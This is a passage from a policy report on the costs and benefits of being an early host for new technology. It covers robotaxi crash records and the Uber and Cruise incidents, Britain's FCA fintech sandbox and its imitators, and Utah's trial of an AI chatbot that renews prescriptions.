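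Most of this is missing for AI. A state that wanted to rely on Utah's approval of Doctronic's chatbot would find no completed trial of prescription renewals and no full assessment to read. The MHRA is testing medical AI in a sandbox called the AI Airlock (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MHRA touts uptick in approvals in 2025-2026 annual report*). Because developers keep replacing their models, regulators would also have to decide when an updated AI system is still the same product. A medicine keeps the same ingredients from one country to the next, yet a substantial change in its manufacturing process is enough to send an application to Route B.

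## Driverless cars: places that allowed them early and places that waited

Driverless cars endanger people only where they drive, but researchers anywhere can study their crashes. Robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves) are therefore a good test of whether places benefit from waiting. Residents of Phoenix and San Francisco took the early risks while New York, Boston and London waited. Most of the evidence those three cities can now use comes from one company, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

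### Light rules in Arizona, permits in California

California began requiring permits for testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2014. Companies also had to report every crash that caused an injury or any property damage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Arizona tried to attract companies with lighter rules. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support testing, and companies needed no special permit to put a self-driving car on the road with a human supervisor.

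In December 2016 Uber started offering self-driving rides in San Francisco without a permit. California revoked the cars' registrations, so Uber sent them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them. Cars can be moved to another state much faster than a chemical plant can. But California kept its permit requirement, and Uber later got a permit and came back. By March 2018, according to the federal National Transportation Safety Board, Uber was testing in San Francisco, Pittsburgh, Toronto, and the Arizona cities of Scottsdale and Tempe.

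### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An Uber employee was sitting in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classed her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then something else, and each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had set it not to brake hard in emergencies and to rely on the operator, who had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving.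 In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blames Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's "insufficient oversight" of testing, and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* faults both Uber and the state.

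Uber's earlier crashes would not have given an outsider much warning. The NTSB counted 37 incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The danger came from how Uber supervised its operators and limited the car's braking. A state could have learned about both by asking for a safety plan. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit one in an application before testing, and that experts review each application.

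Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber closed its Arizona programme that May and laid off about 300 people, so the investment that the light rules had attracted did not last. Other companies slowed their testing too, according to AZPM, an Arizona public broadcaster. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the crash was not only about Uber's test drive in Arizona, Transport Topics reported. The NTSB asked the association of state motor vehicle officials to tell every state about the crash and recommend the same application process. But the NTSB can only make recommendations, so each state could ignore them.

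In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has the power to regulate, ordered companies nationwide to report crashes involving automated vehicles. At first the order covered any physical contact, much like California's rule. Waymo has since driven more driverless miles in Arizona than in any other state except California, and other governments can learn from the crashes there largely because of the federal order.

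### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not shown officials the footage of the dragging when they first met. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video but never pointed out the dragging. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

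Two days after California's decision, Cruise halted its driverless cars everywhere, including in Arizona and Texas. Those states benefited from California's enforcement without having to run their own investigations.

Much of Cruise's early driverless deployment revealed little about how its cars compared with human drivers. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. But Cruise published too little about its mileage for them to calculate a crash rate.

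### What the early hosts gained and bore

Places that allowed driverless cars early got the service years before anyone else. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started limited operation in Austin in 2024. It now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 American cities, according to NetChoice, a technology trade group. The Phoenix area also got a factory in Mesa, where Waymo and a partner fit cars with sensors. The effect on employment is much harder to judge, because new jobs in depots and factories must be weighed against the income that human drivers lose.

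Places that host driverless cars have had to put up with disruption as well as injuries. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city took its complaints to the federal government because of traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power outage. Federal investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Crash statistics include injuries like the child's, but they leave out disruption such as blocked buses and delayed fire engines.

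### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's published comparison of its cars with human drivers covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by June 2026. Teoh and colleagues did a separate study, reading the crash reports themselves and discarding incidents too minor for most people to report. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a third comparison, based on insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results.

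| | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waymo** | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, weighted towards the areas Waymo serves | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer causing serious injury or death |
| **Teoh and colleagues** | About 50 million, 2021–24 | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
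| **Swiss Re and Waymo** | 25.3 million | Insurance claims against human drivers, adjusted for zip code | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |

All three results are in the same direction, though they are not fully independent because the mileage comes from Waymo. The margin of error in the IIHS study is fairly small, with 95% confidence that Waymo's crash rate was between 60% and 75% lower than that of human drivers.

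The size of the benefit depends heavily on which benchmark for human drivers is used. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo raises its benchmark by about half to account for unreported crashes. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS figure is an average for the whole urban area. Waymo's own injury crash rate in the city, 0.67, is still 47% below the IIHS benchmark.

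Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's driverless crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crashes of all driverless operators with those of human drivers. In its sample, someone was hurt in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Occupancy therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. It can't explain why Waymo's cars are in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

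The record is still too short to show whether driverless cars prevent deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS study, drivers covering 50 million miles would be in about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a driver no safer than average would have the same result about one time in three. Waymo acknowledges that even its larger mileage total is too small to compare deaths separately.

### New York, Boston and other American latecomers

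New York has had access to this evidence and still has no driverless taxis. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow them in the state outside New York City, as IT之家's *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望* (2026) reported. The city itself remained closed to them because of opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions, according to Popa's *New York City has defeated Waymo* (2026).

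Companies have tried hard to change this. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying the state in the first half of the year, though most of it went to an Uber-backed campaign about insurance (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). In September, a new Waymo-backed group began arguing for driverless cars on traffic safety grounds (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

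Boston is waiting for its state government. Massachusetts's governor had planned to legalise driverless ride-hailing in an economic development bill, but dropped the provision in the spring after meeting labour leaders, including some from a union that represents over 70,000 gig workers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). In neighbouring Cambridge, groups warned a city committee in October of risks to safety and the local economy (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

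In both states, the known opposition came largely from people who feared for their jobs, so better crash data from Phoenix will not settle the dispute. A waiting government would need to know what happened to drivers' earnings in the cities that went first, and those cities have produced far less evidence about earnings than about crashes.

As a compromise, the Minneapolis council was due to vote in October on requiring a human monitor in every driverless taxi, though the mayor had criticised the measure and could veto it, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). A monitor would keep someone employed and could help passengers. As a safety measure, however, a human monitor is the same safeguard that failed in Tempe, and it is hard to stay alert while watching software that rarely makes a mistake.

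### Britain's permits

Britain passed a national law before it had a driverless taxi service. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The part of the Act that covers passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, and companies can now apply for permits to carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

By early September, no company had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September under ordinary private hire licences. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel and remains legally responsible for the journey. The service will show how the software handles driving in London under supervision, but not what the car would have done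 alone.

British permits resemble California's, but local government has more power over them. The national government can't issue one for London unless Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, agrees. San Francisco had no such veto in August 2023, when state regulators let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services despite the city's objections. The British Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold important safety information. The Law Commission had proposed such an offence in January 2022, before the Cruise collision, so the idea didn't come from that case.

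A London Assembly committee looked directly at San Francisco's experience, taking evidence from Jeff Tumlin, who ran the city's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived and who questioned the companies' safety claims. In its report *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the committee said it was not convinced that American safety results would hold on London's complicated roads. It wanted Transport for London (TfL) to require plans for sharing data, helping disabled passengers and dealing with emergency services. TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide but had given no date.

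### How far the results travel

Results can differ widely even between two American cities. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Applying the Phoenix reduction to San Francisco's human crash rate would have given an expected rate of 0.57 Waymo crashes per million miles. The actual rate was 1.56, nearly three times as high.

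Waymo's figures show the opposite pattern, with 71% fewer injury crashes in Phoenix and 90% fewer in San Francisco. The contrast again comes partly from which human drivers Waymo is compared with. For Austin, the IIHS study found a crash rate 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two Waymo crashes. A city that is waiting can reasonably expect fewer crashes, but it shouldn't plan around another city's exact percentage.

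Snow is a much larger gap in the evidence. Waymo says that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snowfall, so the crash data for its cars and for human drivers are of little use to Boston or Minneapolis in judging winter safety. Floods have already led Waymo to suspend service in Atlanta, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The comparisons also leave out freeways.

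San Francisco is a better guide to London than Phoenix because it is dense and full of pedestrians. But *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes a medieval layout crowded with buses, cyclists and people who cross wherever they like. Crossing away from a marked crossing is legal on most British roads, and Uber's software failed in Tempe because it did not allow for people crossing that way. Cars also drive on the left in Britain, so they turn right across oncoming traffic instead of left. American crash rates can't show how well a company has adapted its software to this difference.

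Britain's legal standard is a careful and competent driver, but the American studies compare Waymo with drivers as they are, including those who are drunk, tired or distracted. A car could have far fewer crashes than this group and still be worse than a careful and competent driver. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other companies or future locations. Waymo's record is therefore weak evidence about the safety of Wayve's cars, even if both companies' cars drive on the same London streets.

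### What waiting cost

If Waymo's safety record would carry over to a city that waited, the number of extra injury crashes from the delay depends on how many miles Waymo would have driven there. Suppose the city gives up 20 million driverless miles in a year, slightly less than Waymo's total in Austin by June 2026. At the average rates in the IIHS study, human drivers would have 1.49 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo 0.28. If each driverless mile replaces a human one, the delay leads to (1.49 − 0.28) × 20, or about 24, more injury crashes.

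Some driverless miles will add to traffic, because the cars travel empty between trips and carry people who would otherwise have taken a bus. The table shows how many injury crashes a year's wait would cause if only half the miles replaced human driving, and how many it would cause using Waymo's own higher benchmark.

| | Every mile replaces a human one | Half the miles do |
|---|---|---|
| **Waymo's rates** | 62 | 24 |
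| **Teoh and colleagues' rates** | 24 | 9 |

Nobody has yet shown that fatal crashes fall by as much as injury crashes did in the IIHS study. If they do, the same 20 million miles would prevent about one fatal crash every three years. These estimates leave out the value of the service to passengers and the losses to drivers.

Places that waited gave up much less safety in the early years than they did later. Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020. At the city's later crash rates, a similar place that allowed the same mileage would have avoided less than a tenth of one injury crash. By 2024 Waymo was driving 20.9 million miles a year in Phoenix, enough to avoid about 23 injury crashes at those rates. A city that waited until 2023 therefore avoided the most uncertain period while giving up very little safety. A city that is still waiting gives up far more each year, if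 its conditions are similar enough for the Phoenix results to apply.

Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That argument works once a government has good reason to think a particular company's cars are safer. In 2023 outsiders could not establish whether Cruise's cars were safer, because they did not know how far the cars had driven. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. A jurisdiction that waited could make this reporting a condition of its first permit.

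What others learn from a new trial also depends on where it takes place. A trial in another warm American city would add miles to an already long record, but a carefully measured one in Boston or Minneapolis would show how the cars perform in snow, which those cities can't learn from Phoenix.

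## The UK's sandbox for financial firms and its imitators

Utah's trial of Doctronic's chatbot is a regulatory sandbox, a format that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) popularised when it opened one for financial firms in 2016. Regulators had allowed supervised trials before. In 2004 the Philippine central bank let two telecoms companies test mobile money, and it issued general rules five years later, according to the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020). The FCA turned such one-off permissions into a standing programme, and dozens of countries copied it within four years.

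### How the sandbox works

A company applies with a plan for testing its product on real customers. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five conditions:

- The product is for the UK market and falls within the FCA's remit.
- It is new, and more than a superficial variation on something already on sale.
- It is likely to give consumers a better deal.
- The company is ready to test, with enough money, adequate safeguards and a way to compensate customers.
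- The company needs the sandbox, for instance because its product doesn't easily fit existing rules.

Most start-ups need the FCA's authorisation before they can test, and the FCA grants them a restricted form that caps their volume of business at the level in the test plan. It can also waive some rules, give individual guidance or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action. In the early years companies entered in groups called cohorts. They can now apply at any time, and a test usually lasts about six months, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. The company then writes a final report and can ask the FCA to lift the restrictions.

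Every company must have an exit plan, so that the test can stop at any point with little harm to customers. The FCA also adds safeguards to suit the product, and its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) gives several examples. One company promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value without interest, so the FCA made it hold extra capital. Many companies that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. In most tests of automated financial advice, a qualified adviser checked what the software recommended. In one test, customers received the advice at once but had to wait for a second message confirming that it was suitable before acting on it.

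### Whether the sandbox helps companies raise money

The FCA received 146 applications for the first two cohorts and accepted 50, and 41 companies went on to test. Three-quarters of the first cohort finished their tests, and at least 40% of those companies received investment during or after the test. The FCA counted this as a success, but it did not report how many similar companies outside the sandbox had found investors.

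Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche made the first independent estimate in 2020 and summarised it in VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*. Using data on British financial technology companies (fintechs) from 2014 to mid-2019, they compared companies that had entered the sandbox with those that entered later. Entry was followed by a 15% increase in capital raised over the next two years, or about $700,000. The chance that a company raised money in a given quarter rose from 6.1% to 9.2%.

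Selection could produce this result even if the sandbox had no effect. The FCA picks companies that have a clear plan and are ready for customers, and investors like such companies too. Comparing early entrants with later ones removes much of this problem, because the FCA accepted both groups. The comparison is less effective at ruling out timing, because a company is likely to apply when it is about to launch, which is also when it looks for investors. Its funding might have jumped that year anyway.

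Cornelli and colleagues offer some evidence that the sandbox itself mattered. The increase was larger for small, young companies, about which investors know least, and smaller for companies whose chief executive had a background in financial law. Such companies presumably need less of the FCA's guidance, whereas a launch should attract investors whoever is in charge. But Allen (2025) points out in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that the economists do not rule out another possibility, that investors may simply treat acceptance as a "stamp of approval". In that case, the sandbox might partly be moving money away from companies that the FCA turned down.

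Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, dealt with selection differently. They matched each sandbox company with a fast-growing start-up of the same age in the same industry, and compared the two before and after the sandbox company entered. Sandbox companies had about twice as many employees as their matches and raised money in 17% of quarters, compared with 13% for the matches. But the sandbox companies did no better after entering than before. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox mainly selects stronger companies. They found much the same when they used the other study's approach of comparing sandbox companies only with each other.

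The two studies conflict less than they appear to, and the funding effect is plausible but unproven. The second study had fundraising data on only 38 sandbox companies and their 38 matches, and its estimates imply that entry could have changed the chance of raising money in a quarter by anything from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The 3-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range. In proportional terms, their result is a rise of a half, which would be outside the range for the companies in the second study. Those companies were already raising money in 20% of quarters before they entered, so a rise of a half would be 10 points.

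Hellmann and colleagues also looked for benefits to companies that never entered the sandbox. When a company joined, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. Rivals may have learned from the sandbox what the FCA would accept. However, the researchers checked nine quarters for each outcome, so about two of the 18 results would look significant by chance at the loosest threshold they used. The FCA may also have favoured industries that were about to grow.

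The FCA is studying how long sandbox companies last. Its preliminary research suggests that about 71% of them were still active in September 2026 (FCA, 2026). That figure has no comparison group, and it includes recent entrants that have had little time to fail. The FCA does not yet know how many still sell the product they tested.

### Copying before the results were in

By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries, some of them announced but not yet open. About a quarter dated from 2016 and 2017, more than half from 2018 and 2019, and a fifth from the first half of 2020. About 70% were in emerging and developing economies.

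The earliest imitators could not have learned from British results, because they set up their sandboxes before the FCA published its first account in October 2017. Later imitators had little besides that account, which was the FCA's assessment of its own programme after one year. Almost two years later, evidence of impact was still "scarce", according to *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion* by CGAP, a partnership that promotes financial services for poor people. Around 50 countries had followed Britain by the time Cornelli and colleagues published their estimate.

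The World Bank reports that some regulators wanted to emulate other countries and that many used a sandbox to signal openness to innovation. Both are reasons to copy quickly, whether or not sandboxes work. About a quarter of regulators did not do a feasibility study first.

Some of the imitators had few companies to test. The World Bank describes sandboxes that attracted few or no applicants, and regulators that had to close theirs and try something else. CGAP gathered public data on 12 sandboxes and found nearly 100 companies, or about eight in each. Allen notes that Arizona's sandbox had one participant in April 2025 and 13 former ones from the previous five years. An international network of regulators tried to let companies test in several countries at once. Its first attempt led to no successful tests, and its second drew 38 applications, of which two reached live testing.

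A sandbox costs money even when no firms use it. CGAP and World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) suggested that running one may cost over $1 million. In another 2019 report, which Allen cites, almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources required. The report also found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test.

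Estonia waited longer, even though it had hundreds of fintech start-ups. Instead of opening a sandbox, its regulator set up a working group in 2016 to advise them, partly to save money. The group spent almost three years gathering information and making reforms before it announced plans for a sandbox. Singapore opened one early, but its authorities have since said that a sandbox should be a last resort.

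### What a later regulator would need to know

Researchers have measured companies' funding, size and survival, and the FCA has counted how many finish their tests. But there is very little published evidence on how often a tested product harmed customers or which safeguards prevented harm, and a regulator deciding whether to permit the same product needs to know both.

The FCA's first report said that every test had followed its standard safeguards, which shows that companies obeyed the rules but not that the rules were enough. One company used its exit plan because too few customers wanted the product. The tests of automated advice must have produced more useful information, since human advisers could correct the software. The report doesn't say how often they did, which would help another country decide whether to keep the human check. It would want to keep the check if advisers had to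 change one recommendation in five, but might drop it if they changed one in a thousand.

Small tests also reveal little about rare harms. Suppose a company tries a product on 300 customers and none is harmed. The true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate a test of 300 people would find no harm about one time in 20. Selling the product to a million people would then harm 10,000 of them. Limiting the number of customers makes the test safer but its result less certain, so a regulator has to keep measuring after the test ends or combine the results of several similar tests.

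Some tests did produce findings that others could use. One company's customers saved significantly more than a comparison group of similar customers, and having that group made the test closer to a proper experiment than most trials in this field. Thailand used a sandbox to test QR-code payments, and its central bank then worked with others, including those of Cambodia and Singapore, on a cross-border system.

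But the FCA keeps companies' proposals confidential and shares information outside the agency only with their consent or when the law compels it. Allen, a law professor who is sceptical of sandboxes, suspects that regulators also become cheerleaders for the companies they have chosen, and so are reluctant to share bad news. She adds that the companies in a sandbox are unrepresentative, because they all volunteered. Regulators learn nothing from a sandbox about companies that already comply with the law or that claim it doesn't apply to them.

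Allen reports research by Doug Sarro, another law professor, on Canada's sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. Regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional finance or had already visibly harmed consumers. The platforms still could not comply with ordinary securities law when their time in the sandbox ran out, and regulators made the exemptions permanent rather than close businesses that now had many customers.

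### Who gained from Britain's early start

Britain paid to design the sandbox, and British consumers took the first risks. Other countries could copy the entry criteria, the restricted authorisation and the exit plan for free, which saved them some work, though they still had to pay for their own staff. They free-rode much less on Britain's test results than on its design, because they got almost no data on harm.

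Britain probably gained more than it lost. If the funding effect is real, British companies got most of the benefit, and the share of their investors from abroad rose after they entered the sandbox. Any boost to other start-ups in the same industries also stayed largely in Britain. Being first gave Britain a further advantage that imitators could not reproduce. A sandbox signals to investors that a country welcomes new financial companies, and Allen argues that the signal is weaker when dozens of countries send it.

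The sandbox seems to have done less to draw companies from abroad. In 2025, 91% of the firms that applied to it or to the FCA's advice service were already British, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*. The sandbox can explain little of Britain's fintech investment, which is second only to that of the United States, because London was a financial centre long before 2016. It is even less certain whether consumers gained. Allen finds that, after a decade, there is "scant—if any—hard evidence" that sandboxes have improved public welfare.

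### More AI and fewer places

The FCA has become much more selective since it stopped using regular cohorts. It accepted 166 of the 501 applications to its first seven cohorts (33%), according to figures it released under freedom of information law (FCA, 2026). In the year to March 2026 it accepted 14 of 142 (10%), though some of the others may still have been awaiting a decision.

AI is now the most common technology among applicants. The FCA reported in November that it featured in 37% of recent applications to the sandbox and the advice service, up from 31% in 2025. Count Finance has used the sandbox to test an app that gives fully automated financial advice. Bourn AI tested a system that uses generative AI and other tools to help assess small businesses for credit. The FCA says it learned from both tests, but its published summaries include no error rates.

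The FCA plans to return to cohorts for some products so that it can compare evidence from companies with similar products. It began with stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. A cohort of automated advisers could show how often human checkers overruled the software, but other countries would learn this only if companies agreed, as a condition of entry, to let the results be published.

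## AI sandboxes in Utah, the EU and the UK

Utah has published how often doctors corrected Doctronic's prescribing chatbot, along with its agreement with the company and the list of permitted drugs. The FCA's published summaries do not include how often human advisers corrected automated financial advice. Other governments can therefore learn more from Utah's trial than from most financial sandboxes, though so far they learn mainly whether doctors agree with the software, and very little about patients' health.

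### Utah's agreements with companies

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company that thinks a state rule blocks its product can ask the office for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which suspends or adapts the rule for that product alone. The agency that regulates the industry must also sign. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the first term lasts up to 12 months, and the office can grant up to two one-year extensions.

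Companies in any industry can apply, but most of the agreements have concerned health. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes two early agreements, with ElizaChat and Dentacor, and the office's website covers five more.

| Company | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| **ElizaChat** | Offers teenagers mental health support through their schools |
| **Dentacor** | Helps to diagnose certain dental conditions |
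| **Doctronic** | Renews prescriptions for chronic conditions |
| **Legion Health** | Renews some psychiatric prescriptions |
| **August AI** | Renews existing prescriptions |
| **Nolla Health** | Diagnoses mild acne and treats it with creams and similar medicines |
| **Expect Fitness** | Screens patients and guides them through physical therapy exercises |

More are likely. The office asked the state's medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI* slides).

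### Who bears the risk of the prescription trial

Software that authorises a prescription would normally break the law against practising medicine without a licence. Utah agreed not to enforce that law against Doctronic for renewals of 192 listed drugs. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

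Patients bear the risk to their health but can sue Doctronic. The company must also cover any claims against the state agencies that signed the contract. But Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The office now says companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

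The position of Doctronic's own doctors is less clear. Their names go on the prescriptions, and the office says the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". But under the original agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber if the doctor relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. A state that copies Utah's text should decide whether it wants that protection.

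The agreement reduces supervision in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| **Two** | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| **Three** | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The office has since made the first phase stricter. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 renewals and get the office's approval before it can advance. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. The change matters most for the smaller classes. Under the old rule, Doctronic could have moved on after handling hardly any renewals of the five drugs that prevent blood clots, where a mistake can be far more dangerous than with a vitamin. Even under the new rule, 250 renewals in a group without a serious error would be compatible with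 a true error rate as high as 1.2%.

### What the doctors found

In May, Utah released results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons such as needing a new laboratory test. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
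| **Renew** | 720 | 655 | 65, wanting more information |
| **Send to a doctor** | 280 | 193 | 87, finding the software too cautious |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. That figure overstates the software's performance, because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned and so could only raise the approval rate. Even at that rate, there were about 22 renewals in every 1,000 requests that neither doctor thought ready to approve. In phase three, if the software had not improved, reviewers would see one or two of those 22, and the rest would already have gone to the pharmacy.

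Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements it had analysed by about the third month as none, minor or minor to moderate. According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. This provides a human benchmark for the agreement rate, but the trial still has no comparison group for patients' health.

Fierce Healthcare warned that the sample was small. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case from information that the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new symptom and the chatbot never asked about it, the reviewer could easily miss it too. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered making the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. The slides later listed changes to the pilot, including better use of those records and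 independent checks of the reported data.

About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The lack of reported incidents is only mildly reassuring, because Doctronic has to report a bad outcome only if it learns of one. It may not learn that a patient fell ill weeks after a renewal if the patient went to a hospital whose staff didn't know about the trial.

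There is even less evidence on benefits. The office said it had no robust data because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases, which were meant to show whether patients got their medicine sooner or took it more regularly. In August, ten months into the agreement's initial twelve-month term, the trial was still in phase one.

The evidence on safety has a similar gap. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state refused the medical board's request for a suspension because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That review is a good reason to think the patients were safe, but a neighbouring state wants to know what happens without the doctor, and phase one provides no evidence on that.

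### Who has used Utah's results

Utah itself has made the most use of them. It removed the drug for irregular heartbeats and butalbital, a barbiturate in a headache remedy, from Doctronic's list. A working group of the medical board now meets the office regularly and comments on proposals. Stevens (2026) reported in October, in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, that outside evaluators will vet new applications. Legion Health's agreement has tighter restrictions and clearer audit rules than Doctronic's original one, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

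This learning came from critics as well as from data. Many of the changes, such as the rules on liability and outside evaluation, addressed objections that doctors and academics could have raised before the first patient enrolled. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) was still urging the board to press for strong safeguards.

No law on AI prescribing has yet come out of the trial. The office lists five recent laws that it supported, on subjects including deepfakes, social media and disclosure. The closest match to one of its pilots is a 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which ElizaChat makes. The law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bans the sale of identifiable health data, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The office's account of the law mentions no results from ElizaChat. *Governing AI for Mental Health* points out that the law's clinical safety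 measures are essentially voluntary, because companies adopt them only if they want a legal defence. It also notes that the law never defines meaningful involvement by clinicians, which a trial might have helped to do.

Other states have adopted Utah's sandbox format more readily than its findings. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have sandbox frameworks, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. If they admit Doctronic, the most useful information from Utah may be how often doctors agreed with the software in phase one, broken down by type of drug. These states could then limit close initial supervision to the drugs where doctors often disagreed with the software.

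### The EU's duty to open sandboxes

Utah chose to go first, while the EU's AI Act requires every member state to provide a sandbox, alone or with others. The original deadline was August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved it to 2 August 2027. In September, much of the system was planned but not yet operating, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026).

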